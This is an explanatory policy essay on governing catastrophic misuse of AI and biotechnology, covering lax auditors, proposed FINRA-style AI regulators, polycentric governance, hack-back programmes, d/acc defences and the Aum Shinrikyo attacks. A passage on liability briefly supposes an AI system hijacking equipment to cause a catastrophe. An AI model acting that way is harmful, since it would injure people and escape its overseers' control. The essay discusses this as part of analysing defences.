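If companies can choose who inspects them, they may choose whoever finds the least. Suppose ten developers each hire one of two auditors, and an auditor makes $2 million a year from each client. Developers prefer a lax auditor because a strict one delays their releases. If the auditors are equally strict, they get five clients each and make $10 million a year, but if one is laxer, it gets all ten clients and makes $20 million.

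| | Auditor B is strict | Auditor B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor A is strict** | A earns $10 million, B earns $10 million | A earns nothing, B earns $20 million |
| **Auditor A is lax** | A earns $20 million, B earns nothing | A earns $10 million, B earns $10 million |

*Yearly profits of two auditors competing for ten clients*

Each auditor earns $10 million more by being lax, whatever the other does, so both become lax. They then make the same profits as if both had been strict, but the public is less safe. Something similar happened with the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark note that the law shielded these agencies from liability for their mistakes and that no government body formally oversaw them.

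A government could assign auditors at random, so that they no longer have an incentive to attract clients. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid the auditors from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories reduced it. But factory emissions are much easier to measure twice than the chance that someone will get past an AI model's safeguards. Random assignment would also remove part of what Hadfield and Clark want from a market, because a regulator could no longer win clients with a better method.

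Making auditors liable for disasters would help less, because most of them could not pay the damages. If lax audits added one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, an auditor with $50 million in assets would gain $10 million a year by being lax and expect to lose only $500,000 a year.

The threat of losing a licence could be stronger. If the licence is worth $100 million in future profits, being lax is unprofitable once the government has more than a 10 per cent chance each year of catching the auditor and revoking its licence. A government that waited for a disaster would be much less likely to catch a lax auditor, so it would have to retest some of the models that auditors had approved. It could also encourage auditors to report each other, which Hadfield and Clark expect them to do anyway because each wants its competitors' clients.

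Under Ball's proposal, if the government revoked a private body's licence, every developer it had certified would also lose its protection from lawsuits, so a careful developer would have a reason to avoid a lax body. Thomas doubts this would work for specialised bodies with few members, where there is less pressure from peers. If a body is large, the government may hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would punish most of the industry for one developer's failure. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting how much of the market one regulator can serve, which would make a licence easier to revoke.

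All of these remedies need a government willing to pay for oversight. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify much of its own work. According to Hadfield and Clark, government inspectors had repeatedly warned before the crashes that oversight was underfunded and inadequate.

### The American debate in 2026

In 2026 the idea of a FINRA for AI moved quickly from a law student's proposal to the White House. Thomas, the student, published his first article in April. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a similar body for frontier AI, with industry funding and federal oversight. OpenAI also called for federal rules, arguing in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that voluntary commitments were not enough. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his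 own version. Three days later, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

Under Google's plan, independent auditors would at first check once a year whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework. The developer could correct problems before the auditors finished their report, which would go confidentially to the industry body. Until that body had written substantive standards, a developer with a weak framework could pass the audit by following it. Google's announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), called the audits "voluntary", although the white paper compares the new body to regulators with binding rules. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan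 Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that by separating frontier risks from everyday ones, Google was influencing which harms lawmakers would treat as serious.

The Treasury-backed plan would reportedly put the new regulator under the SEC. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) objects that the SEC knows how to supervise such bodies but lacks both the technical expertise and the security clearances to test models for biological and cyber threats. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing AI testing centre, and give independent members a majority on the board. He would also let the supervisor write a rule itself if the industry body missed a deadline. Without that power, the industry would do best by writing one set of minimal rules and stopping there.

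Others want to rely more on the market. In The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that customers can reward companies with better rules, and that companies can test and change their policies faster than a state can change its laws. Market pressure may work when customers bear the harm themselves, as with privacy, but it is a poor way to prevent mass-casualty misuse, because hardly any customer will pay more to protect strangers from other customers.

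Gavoor (2026), in *Governing AI Without Agencies*, expects self-regulation to dominate in the near term because Congress is slow and recent court decisions have weakened federal agencies. The government could encourage good industry standards by making them a condition of federal contracts. Gavoor regards antitrust law as the main legal limit.

*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier 2026), which the libertarian Cato Institute published in August, raises a constitutional objection. Congress cannot give coercive power to a private body unless public officials keep the final say. In a preliminary ruling in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI regulator that could block a model's release would have comparable power over a developer.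 But closer government supervision makes a private body slower and less independent. Frazier says this has already happened to FINRA, especially since Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975.

Frazier would divide the work among several private bodies. One for biological risks might answer to the health department, and one for cyber risks to the federal cybersecurity agency. They would write standards and test models, while a public agency would make or promptly review any decision to punish a developer or stop a release. This public control may satisfy the courts, but a single general-purpose model would have to pass several bodies' tests, and Frazier admits developers might try to choose the most lenient body. Thomas's design already includes public approval of rules and a right of appeal, so the two disagree more about how much one private body should do than about who should have final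 authority.

Meanwhile, the government and the developers adopted weaker arrangements that did not need a new federal law. Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported these dates in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditor deadline.

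Illinois went further in July 2026, when it adopted the first American state law requiring large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, by which time developers will probably have released several more generations of models.

Some developers have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication.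 Such evaluators can see problems that an annual audit would miss, including problems with models that the company uses only internally. However, they cannot punish the company and rely mainly on publicity. INPO's inspectors were in a similar position, except that a public regulator could act on what they found.

### Companies that refuse and users who attack

Whether a company can escape by refusing to take part depends mostly on whether the law makes participation a condition of doing business.

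| Arrangement | A company that refuses | A malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary association | Loses only the benefits of membership | Affected only if members choose to check their customers |
| FINRA-style body | Cannot legally operate | Affected through binding rules on how members check customers |
| Regulatory market | Cannot legally operate | Affected through compulsory tests of safeguards |
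| Ball's certification | Stays open to lawsuits | Affected through the standards for certified developers |
| White House accord | Can decline to sign | Affected only if the companies' controls cover misuse |
| Illinois audit law | Must comply if it is large enough | Affected only if audits lead to better safeguards |
| Embedded evaluators | Can decline to admit them | Affected only if the company acts on their findings |

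*How each arrangement affects non-participants and attackers*

Compulsory membership also has gaps. Thomas would initially require it for any developer with a model that took at least 10^26 calculations to train, a threshold that only a handful of models met in 2026. A smaller or more efficient model could fall below the threshold and still be dangerous. He would let the supervisor change the threshold and add individual companies that were plainly trying to avoid it.

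Foreign developers are harder to regulate. Thomas would prohibit American cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model unless the industry body had certified it. For open-weight models, the supervisor would keep a register of those that had passed its tests. Businesses running one would have to declare, under threat of penalties, that they had not weakened its safeguards. This would probably work well for a bank or a hospital, which has a reputation to protect and can pay a fine, but someone planning a mass killing could download the model without making this declaration. Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that governments will struggle to control bad actors as powerful open models spread.

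An industry body could do more about attackers who use its members' services. FINRA's rules require member brokers to guard against money laundering by their customers. An AI body could similarly require developers to verify the identity of users who want advanced help with biology, keep records and report serious suspicions. It could also test developers with planted suspicious accounts. Thomas would also give the body's members an antitrust exemption for safety work, which would make it easier for them to warn each other about users they had banned. But the body could punish only developers that broke these rules and, like a mutual insurer, would have to leave attackers to the police.

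## Overlapping authorities and decentralised defence

Suppliers, insurers, industry bodies and police forces can each stop some attacks, but none of them commands the rest. The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom argued for decades that overlapping authorities often do better than a single one. Their evidence came mostly from city services, water supplies and forests, where people can usually recover from a mistake.

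### Why many authorities can work well

In the 1950s many scholars thought American metropolitan areas were chaotic because so many separate governments served each one. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied in 1961 by introducing the concept of polycentricity. They argued that formally independent authorities can still work as a system if they compete, make contracts with each other or take their disputes to a central body. The theory therefore allows for courts and national governments.

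Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the idea of polycentric governance by comparing American police departments that served similar neighbourhoods. They never found a large department that outperformed smaller ones in direct services to citizens, but metropolitan areas did better with only a few providers of radio communications and crime laboratories. Biosecurity tasks might divide in a similar way. A laboratory manager is well placed to notice a missing sample, but few towns need their own facility for identifying engineered viruses.

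Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, explained that people in such systems can use local knowledge, learn from each other's experiments and monitor each other. Larger units are still useful for dealing with local tyrants and people who don't contribute, and for funding major research. She applied this to climate change, where cities and households could cut emissions before governments agreed on a treaty, and many would benefit directly, such as through lower heating bills.

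The theory suits climate change better than mass-casualty misuse because emissions cuts add up. If nine of ten equal cities halve their emissions, the total falls by 45 per cent. Keeping a dangerous virus away from attackers is closer to a weakest-link problem.

### Ostrom's design principles

Elinor Ostrom is best known for studying shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She looked for specific rules that worked everywhere and found none, so she looked instead for general features that long-lasting systems shared. Her list of "design principles", in its later form, had eight main headings:

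1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's costs are in proportion to their benefits.
3. Most of the people affected can help to change the rules.
4. The users, or people who answer to them, monitor the resource and each other.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
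7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, local bodies work within larger ones.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later examined over 100 studies of these principles, and two-thirds of the studies supported them.

Clear boundaries help authorities govern people who need permission. A government can register every laboratory that works with a regulated virus, much as an irrigation group lists its farmers. But someone who builds a virus at home will not be on the register, and the virus can spread beyond any boundary.

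Rules that suit local conditions also help, because a hospital and a vaccine factory need different precautions. But those who pay for precautions get little of the benefit. A DNA supplier, for example, pays for screening that almost entirely benefits strangers.

Scientists who help write the rules can point out which ones would obstruct research without stopping an attacker. However, a pandemic could affect everyone in the world, and not everyone can take part in writing the rules.

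Monitoring works on an irrigation canal because a farmer who takes water out of turn leaves less for the next farmer, who probably knows him and has a reason to complain. Someone preparing a pathogen takes nothing from his neighbours, and the people he endangers may never have heard of him. If he works in a shared laboratory, his colleagues have the best chance of noticing what he is doing, but specialists disagree about whether they would.

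Graduated sanctions depend on the community surviving the first offence. A farmer who takes water out of turn once may have misread the schedule, and a small fine is enough to warn him. Someone who releases a pathogen may kill thousands of people the first time, and the threat of a heavier penalty next time is useless. Graduated penalties still suit gatekeepers. A supplier that skips a customer check could get a warning, then a fine, and finally lose its certificate. Mild first penalties may also make laboratories more willing to report their own accidents.

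Quick dispute resolution would help researchers wrongly refused by a supplier or AI developer. Government recognition matters to companies that need an antitrust exemption before they can cooperate. Working within larger bodies may be the most useful principle, because a laboratory can watch its own staff while a national agency inspects the laboratory and shares warnings with other countries.

Learning by trial and error has the same weakness as graduated sanctions. Cities can try several ways of charging for water and copy the best, but nobody can safely compare ways of preventing engineered pandemics by waiting to see which ones fail. Harmless tests avoid part of this problem. For example, the test orders for 1918 influenza material exposed weak screening by DNA suppliers.

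Even unusually good cooperation may not be enough to control a dangerous technology. In laboratory experiments by Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned 90 per cent of the maximum possible from a shared resource. That would be an excellent result for a fishery, where a few cheats do little harm, but a poor one for DNA screening, where a few could do serious harm.

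Replacing voluntary cooperation with a weak rule can also make things worse. Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Colombian villagers who used local forests. Some groups could discuss how much to take from an imaginary forest. Others had an official limit, with a one in 16 chance of inspection in each round, and took more than the groups that talked. A government that regulates laboratories but rarely inspects them may therefore make scientists less careful than they were.

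### Whether defence is a single good

Economists usually treat national defence as a public good that only a state can provide in sufficient quantity. Coyne and Goodman (2020), in *Polycentric Defense*, argue that defence is many goods, which protect areas of very different sizes. A national missile defence system may protect everyone, but a single interceptor cannot guard New York and Los Angeles at once. A metal detector protects only the people in one building, so the building's owner has a reason to pay for it.

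Supporters of dividing defence among many providers claim that it has four advantages. People on the spot know more and can act faster. Providers can compete and experiment. If one fails, the others keep working, and no single body has enough power to turn on the people it protects.

Examples of decentralised defence include the passengers on United Flight 93, who fought the hijackers on 11 September 2001 and kept them from reaching their target while the federal government struggled to respond in time. Passengers on other flights stopped a man with a bomb in his shoe later that year and one with a bomb in his underwear in 2009. During the civil rights movement, Black Americans who could not rely on the police organised armed groups to protect activists.

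In all these cases the defenders could see the attack and had their own lives or friends to protect. An engineered pandemic would probably begin without anyone noticing. By the time people fell ill, the attacker might be far away, and overpowering him would not stop the disease.

Coyne and Goodman's example of Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, is a closer analogy. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so it also deters them from stealing cars that don't. Uncertainty about which DNA suppliers screen their orders might deter misuse in a similar way. But an undeterrable actor, unlike a car thief who wants to stay out of prison, would risk ordering from any supplier that might fill the order.

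Coyne and Goodman also describe national defence without a central command. They cite Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's study of 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006, in which nonviolent campaigns were nearly twice as likely to succeed as violent ones. These movements benefited from large numbers of participants but could succeed even if many people stayed at home, whereas supplier screening is much less tolerant of non-participation.

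Coyne and Goodman accept that some threats could affect a whole nation, but think most are local. Their argument for decentralised defence is strong when the threat is a bomb in a stadium, but weak when the task is to find whoever made a contagious virus. It is stronger again once the virus is spreading, because schools can filter their own air and families can wear masks.

### Private disruption of criminal networks

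Companies and governments already share the work of policing the internet. In October 2026 Microsoft acted against three services that helped Chinese cybercriminals imitate banks, postal companies and other trusted organisations. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* that the services had enabled more than 750 million messages to Microsoft's customers since January.

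The investigation began when Japanese police noticed a wave of fraudulent messages. Microsoft traced them to a group of related services, which it infiltrated with help from a security firm. It then worked with the police and Health-ISAC, a security organisation for the healthcare industry, to obtain an American court order that let Microsoft seize and redirect the services' web domains. Microsoft also disabled more than 20,000 accounts linked to one of the services and passed information to law enforcement agencies.

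In September Microsoft used a court order against EvilTokens, an AI-enabled service linked to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes, according to CircleID's *Microsoft Disrupts EvilTokens AI Cybercrime Service Linked to 12,000 Compromised Inboxes*. British police arrested the people allegedly behind it. Governments also do this work themselves. In November American authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized domains that criminals had used to spread it (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*).

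This cooperation works partly because each participant contributes something the others lack. Microsoft can see attacks on its own systems and wants to protect paying customers. The court has the authority to take over a domain, and the police can arrest people. Mistakes are also easier to correct than in a physical raid, since a court can return a domain to its owner.

Criminals can replace domains and accounts, so Microsoft has to keep repeating these operations. Each one can still be worthwhile if it prevents fraud for a few months. Delaying someone making a pathogen for a similar time would help only if the police could find him before he started again.

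### Licensed counter-attack

In 2026 American politicians proposed letting companies do much more than seize domains. In July Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to revive letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave private ships to capture enemy vessels and keep some of the proceeds. Under the bill, private hackers would attack foreign cybercriminals and split the profits with the government.

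President Trump chose a more cautious approach on 12 August, in the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It created a programme for approved companies to break into foreign criminals' computers to spy on or disrupt them. The law firm Cooley's summary, *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), explains that officials from the Justice and Homeland Security departments must approve each operation. Companies must post a bond of at least $1 million and undergo an annual evaluation.

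The case for the programme is that the government has too few people to pursue most cybercriminals. Hardy (2026), in *Missed the Marque*, accepts this but doubts that the best companies will join, since the memorandum offers no clear way to make money. The programme also depends on a reading of American hacking law that no court has tested. Cooley adds that an American contract does not protect companies from prosecution in the country where the computers are. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* says the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether the effort succeeds.

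The most dangerous mistake would be attacking the wrong target. Criminals often work through hijacked computers, so a counter-attack may damage another victim, such as a hospital. A company that identifies the right target 95 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of hitting at least one wrong target in 20 operations, if its mistakes are independent.

A mistake could also provoke a foreign government. The memorandum excludes as targets groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that a state-supported group remains a permitted target unless there is "clear intelligence" that it is in one of those categories. A government might regard an attack on such a group as an attack on itself.

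The memorandum tries to limit the damage by requiring a company that accidentally hits an American person or system to stop at once and notify the government. Companies must also report any reasonable belief that an operation could kill someone or amount to an armed attack. These duties help after something has gone wrong, but court orders provide an independent check beforehand, because a judge reviews Microsoft's evidence, whereas the officials who approve counter-attacks also run the programme.

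Letters of marque would be especially unsuitable for preventing mass murder. They reward companies for finding criminals with money to seize, and someone who wants to start an epidemic may have none. A company that raided a laboratory by mistake could also release a pathogen or destroy legitimate research.

### Multipolar active shields

Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson propose a much more ambitious form of decentralised defence in Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*. They worry about "small kills all", their name for a trend in which ever fewer people can cause ever greater destruction. They also fear that a world government strong enough to prevent this would be a single point of failure, a danger the economist Robin Hanson has stressed.

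Their alternative is a "multipolar active shield". An active shield is a network of machines that detects attacks and responds automatically. It would be multipolar because many independent parties would own and operate parts of it. The system would work in three steps:

1. Sensors would watch the use of dangerous technologies and store what they recorded in encrypted form, so that nobody could read it.
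2. Software would check the encrypted data for danger signs that the parties had agreed in advance. It would reveal information only when it found one.
3. Robots or other machines would then stop the attack. If one party used its machines illegitimately, the others would combine to shut that part of the system down.

A bomb-sniffing dog reveals whether a bag contains explosives and nothing else about its contents. Cryptographers have developed ways to do something similar with data. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer analyse data without decrypting it, and some face-recognition systems already use it to report only whether a picture shows a particular suspect. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. SecureDNA's encrypted screening of DNA orders is a small working example, although customers submit their orders voluntarily.

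Duettmann and her co-authors also point to ThinThread, a surveillance prototype that William Binney helped to develop at the US National Security Agency. It would have kept personal data encrypted until a judge found probable cause to link someone to a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections. ThinThread suggests that surveillance with such limits is technically possible, but its cancellation shows how easily an agency can reject them.

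Even a well-designed system could reveal a great deal about innocent people. Duettmann and colleagues accept that homes might have to be monitored, because a small building could hold enough equipment to make many weapons. If sensors monitored 100 million homes and each home had one false alarm every thousand years on average, the system would expose about 100,000 households a year.

The enforcers could restrain each other only if no likely alliance among them controlled most of the force. With seven equal parties, any four could overpower the other three. If one party had 60 per cent of the force, the other six could not stop it even together. Military power is very unequal today, and Duettmann and colleagues acknowledge that the United States and China would have to give up much of their power.

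They acknowledge several other problems. Secretly reading private data leaves no visible sign, unlike a robot attacking somebody, so the operators would have to prove that they weren't abusing information that outsiders were not allowed to inspect. The system would also depend on its sensors and might act on false information if someone tampered with them.

Building the shield could start a war. A country that finished first might use its machines to dominate the others, so its rivals would have a reason to attack before it finished. Strategists call this problem first-strike instability, and Duettmann and colleagues say they have "no simple answer" to it. They recommend that all parties deploy the system at the same time, but a country that agreed could still cheat. They also have a "great fear" that an active shield would amount to a permanent military takeover.

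Their hope that voluntary controls will help in the meantime is hard to reconcile with the danger they describe. They argue that if 99 per cent of people follow such controls, the rest of civilisation can deal with the other 1 per cent. This may be true of most weapons, but if a small group can kill everyone, the remaining 1 per cent is still enough people to do it.

The proposal is most useful as a guide to designing surveillance that governments might build anyway. Encrypting the data and giving several independent bodies a veto over access would be better than letting one agency read everything. The proposal is much less convincing as a way to avoid central power, because the parties would first have to agree on one set of danger signs and prevent anyone from deploying a rival system.

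### Defences that police nobody

Some defences work without finding the attacker. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin calls for more of them in *d/acc* (2025), short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they threaten, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software, without giving more power to central authorities.

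Buterin imagines a dangerous new virus in 2042. Within about a day of identifying its genetic sequence, scientists release an update that lets pocket air testers recognise it. Instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks, and any modern medical facility can follow them. Most buildings already filter their air. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when a tester detects the virus and stay at home if they are infected, and the epidemic dies out within two months.

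Whether this would work depends on how many people each infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks when that number stays below one. Suppose the number starts at three and filtration halves it to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people then follow precautions that reduce how much they spread the virus by 60 per cent, the number falls by a further 36 per cent, to 0.96.

| Starting number | With filtration | With filtration and precautions |
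|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 6 | 3.8 |

*People infected by each case, on the assumptions above*

In the first row, the defence succeeds even though 40 per cent of people ignore the precautions, so it tolerates far more non-participants than supplier screening does. It also works against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents. The other rows show its limits. A more contagious virus would keep spreading until people had a vaccine or took stronger measures. The air testers would also be useless until someone had noticed and sequenced the virus, although filtration would already be working.

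Software can be defended in a similar way. Formal verification mathematically proves that a program behaves as specified, and sandboxing confines a program so that a fault in it does less damage. Neither requires monitoring users. But secure software does not stop a biological virus from spreading, and air filters would do little against a nuclear explosion.

Buterin also argues that central authorities can be a source of danger. He criticises the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that COVID-19 was airborne. When many organisations can test ideas independently, one organisation's mistake is less likely to mislead everyone. The Ostroms make the same argument for experimentation, and it suits defensive technology well because a failed experiment, such as an air filter that works poorly, does not cause a catastrophe.

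### Who would pay for defence

Some defensive technology partly pays for itself. Suppose air filtration costs an employer $200 per worker each year and saves $150 by reducing ordinary illness. If it is also worth $100 to everyone else because it slows pandemics, society gains from installing it but the employer loses $50. A subsidy of slightly more than $50 per worker would persuade the employer to install it.

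A vaccine against a virus that does not yet exist has no ordinary customers. The work may also be hard to sell if its developers publish their methods for anyone to use, as Buterin would like. He has therefore helped to develop new ways to fund public goods. One is quadratic funding, in which a project with donations c₁, c₂ and so on receives a total of

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Under quadratic funding, if one person gives a project $100, the project gets $100. If 100 people give $1 each, it gets $10,000, with the extra $9,900 coming from a common fund. The formula rewards broad support and gives small donors more reason to contribute. But someone has to fill the common fund, and a dishonest donor could divide one gift among many false names.

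Buterin acknowledges the further criticism that quadratic funding can become a popularity contest in which useful but obscure projects lose. Under his newer proposal, deep funding, jurors compare how much two projects contributed to a particular result. Competing AI models estimate the answers to many more such comparisons, and the jurors' answers determine how much weight each model gets. This could direct money to neglected work but also leaves open where the money would come from.

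Private investors are paying for some defence. 80,000 Hours reports that Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start technology businesses, launched a programme inspired by Buterin's ideas. Investors will prefer products that people want to buy before a disaster, so they are more likely to fund security software than a stockpile of masks.

The law could also create demand for security. Buterin suggests making owners of equipment liable if an AI system hijacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Owners would then have a reason to secure their computers and laboratories, although a catastrophe could leave many of them unable to pay damages.

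### Whether defence can outpace attack

New dangers may spread faster than people can install defences. If a country fitted filters in 5 per cent of its public buildings each year, it would take ten years to cover half, while someone could copy a dangerous open-weight AI model in a few hours. AI can also speed up defence by finding faults in software and helping to design vaccines. This helps most when research is the slowest step, and less when construction or manufacturing is.

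The objection Buterin found most compelling was that superintelligent AI might arrive within about five years, too soon for the defensive technologies he advocates to be ready. He would first rely on liability. If that proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency, to give people time to prepare.

Under one version of this plan, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. The bodies would have to approve all the chips or none, making it difficult to exempt a favoured company or army. Consumer computers would not need approval. Buterin thinks laptops will probably be able to do in about five years what supercomputers can do now, so he regards the pause only as a way to gain time.

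The plan would divide authority among three bodies, but any one of them could halt most of the world's advanced AI by withholding its approval. Governments would also have to make manufacturers build the control mechanism into their chips, and would have to inspect data centres for chips without it.

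## What a central authority must be able to do

Buterin's emergency brake on AI chips would divide authority among three bodies, but governments would still have to compel manufacturers to comply and inspect data centres. Other private arrangements also depend on the state. The nuclear industry's inspectors could turn to a regulator with the power to close a plant, and Microsoft needed a court order to take over criminals' web domains. The gaps in private enforcement suggest that a public authority would need seven powers.

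A central authority need not be a single agency. Many police forces can enforce one law, but their lists of suspects are much less useful if the forces don't share them.

| Gap in private arrangements | Power that fills it | One body or many? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms and buyers can stay outside | Bind everyone by law | One rule, many enforcers |
| Each firm sees only part of a plot | Gather secret intelligence and keep a watchlist | One list, many users |
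| Nobody may enter a suspect's house | Search and arrest before harm | Many police forces that share information |
| An attacker needs only one careless owner | Keep scarce materials in custody | Many custodians, one accounting system |
| A firm can profit by carrying on | Stop a release or close a site quickly | One body with clear authority in each country |
| Losses exceed what insurers can pay | Pay with public money | Any government that can borrow enough |
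| An attacker can buy abroad | Agree on rules across borders | One minimum rule, many states |

*Powers that private arrangements lack*

### What people knew about Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway. By early 1995 its neighbours, its suppliers, several lawyers, reporters and at least four police forces each had some of the evidence about it.

Neighbours had complained twice about Aum Shinrikyo's laboratories. In mid-1993 about 100 people reported foul fumes from one of the cult's buildings in Tokyo. The cult refused to let officials inside, and they found no obvious danger from the street. Members later admitted that they had been spraying anthrax bacteria, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). In July 1994 a strong smell spread from the cult's compound near Mount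 Fuji. The cult turned the police away, and they did not pursue the matter.

Lawyers knew more, which put them in danger. In November 1989 cult members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for families opposed to the cult, along with his wife and baby son. Someone found a cult badge in their home. A few months later the police received an anonymous letter and a map showing where the child's body was, but their search found nothing, according to the Cult Education Institute's *30 years after sarin attack*. In April 1994 a group of lawyers warned police that the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, was talking about the nerve gas sarin in his sermons. On 9 May his followers put sarin on the car of another lawyer who worked for the cult's victims, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice.

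The suppliers probably knew least. The cult bought the ingredients for sarin through front companies, so a seller may have seen only an order from what looked like an ordinary business.

On 27 June 1994 the cult sprayed sarin from a truck in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of three judges who were about to rule in a case against it. Eight people died. Suspicion first fell on a local man who kept chemicals at home. *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?* (Schreiber, 2026) reports that within a month police in Nagano, the prefecture that includes Matsumoto, had traced purchases of sarin ingredients to one of the cult's front companies. In October a detective posing as a hiker collected soil near the compound, and by mid-November police chemists had found sarin residue in it.

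The subway attack came four months later, on 20 March 1995. In the meantime, a newspaper reported the soil result on its front page, and an American weapons expert warned in a magazine that the Tokyo subway was vulnerable. On 16 March, a weekly reported that police were preparing a major raid, probably by early May. Asahara ordered the attack to prevent a raid, according to the ministry's *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*. Two days after the attack, about 2,500 officers searched 25 of the cult's sites.

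### Why nobody acted in time

The evidence against Aum was spread across Japan's prefectural police forces. Nagano had the chemical purchases, Kanagawa had the Sakamoto case, Miyazaki had the kidnapping of an innkeeper, and Aum's compound was in Yamanashi. The forces shared information poorly. Police were also reluctant to investigate a religion, and a 1951 law protecting religious freedom made oversight difficult, according to the Cult Education Institute's *25 years after Tokyo subway attack, Aum is a shadow*.

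Tatsuo Kainaka, a prosecutor who led the later investigations, also blamed gaps in the law. In an interview reprinted in Facts and Details' *Trials of Aum Shinrokyo Cult Members and Fate of the Cult*, he said no law punished making sarin. When police caught a senior member with parts for automatic rifles in a car park, the best charge they could find was unlawful entry. Kainaka said one of Sakamoto's killers had sent the 1990 map, hoping to exchange a confession for a lighter sentence. Japan had no plea bargaining, so prosecutors could not make the deal.

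The journalist David Kaplan, whom Schreiber interviewed, called the authorities' conduct "disgraceful" and said they had ignored complaints of fraud, kidnapping and even murder. His criticism is stronger for the early years, since kidnapping and murder were already crimes and could have justified a search. Kainaka's explanation matters more for late 1994. By then police had a soil sample, and a ban on sarin would have given them an immediate reason to act. Japan passed such a ban in April 1995, and in 1996 it changed the law to let prefectural forces pursue such cases beyond their own borders.

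The warnings about Aum Shinrikyo look clearer now than they did at the time. Religion in the News called the case exceptional because so much of the media's reporting on the cult turned out to be true. Police who raided every unpopular sect accused by its neighbours would mostly search innocent people. But the police had many chances to catch this cult. As Bleek found in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, repeated failures with biological weapons did not dissuade it, and some of those failures produced complaints.

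Private investigators did much of the early detection, but they could not protect themselves. The cult filed more than 60 lawsuits within 18 months of becoming a recognised religion, and its members attacked reporters and lawyers. It also refused entry to anyone without the power to force entry.

### Acting before anyone gets hurt

Police can act early only if preparing an attack is already a crime. The United States had the same gap in its law as Japan. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a microbe supplier, using the letterhead of an invented laboratory. The supplier grew suspicious when he phoned to complain about the delay. Police found the vials in his car, but owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud.

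Congress regulated transfers of dangerous pathogens in 1996, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it regulated possession too. Suppliers can't stop someone who already has a pathogen from keeping it, so only a law can restrict possession. Local police can enforce such a law if it defines the banned materials the same way everywhere.

Police also need to be able to search with less evidence than a conviction requires. In most countries, a judge can issue a warrant when there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. This avoids the problem with Rothbard's rule, under which searchers might not be allowed to enter a house without proof that can only be found inside.

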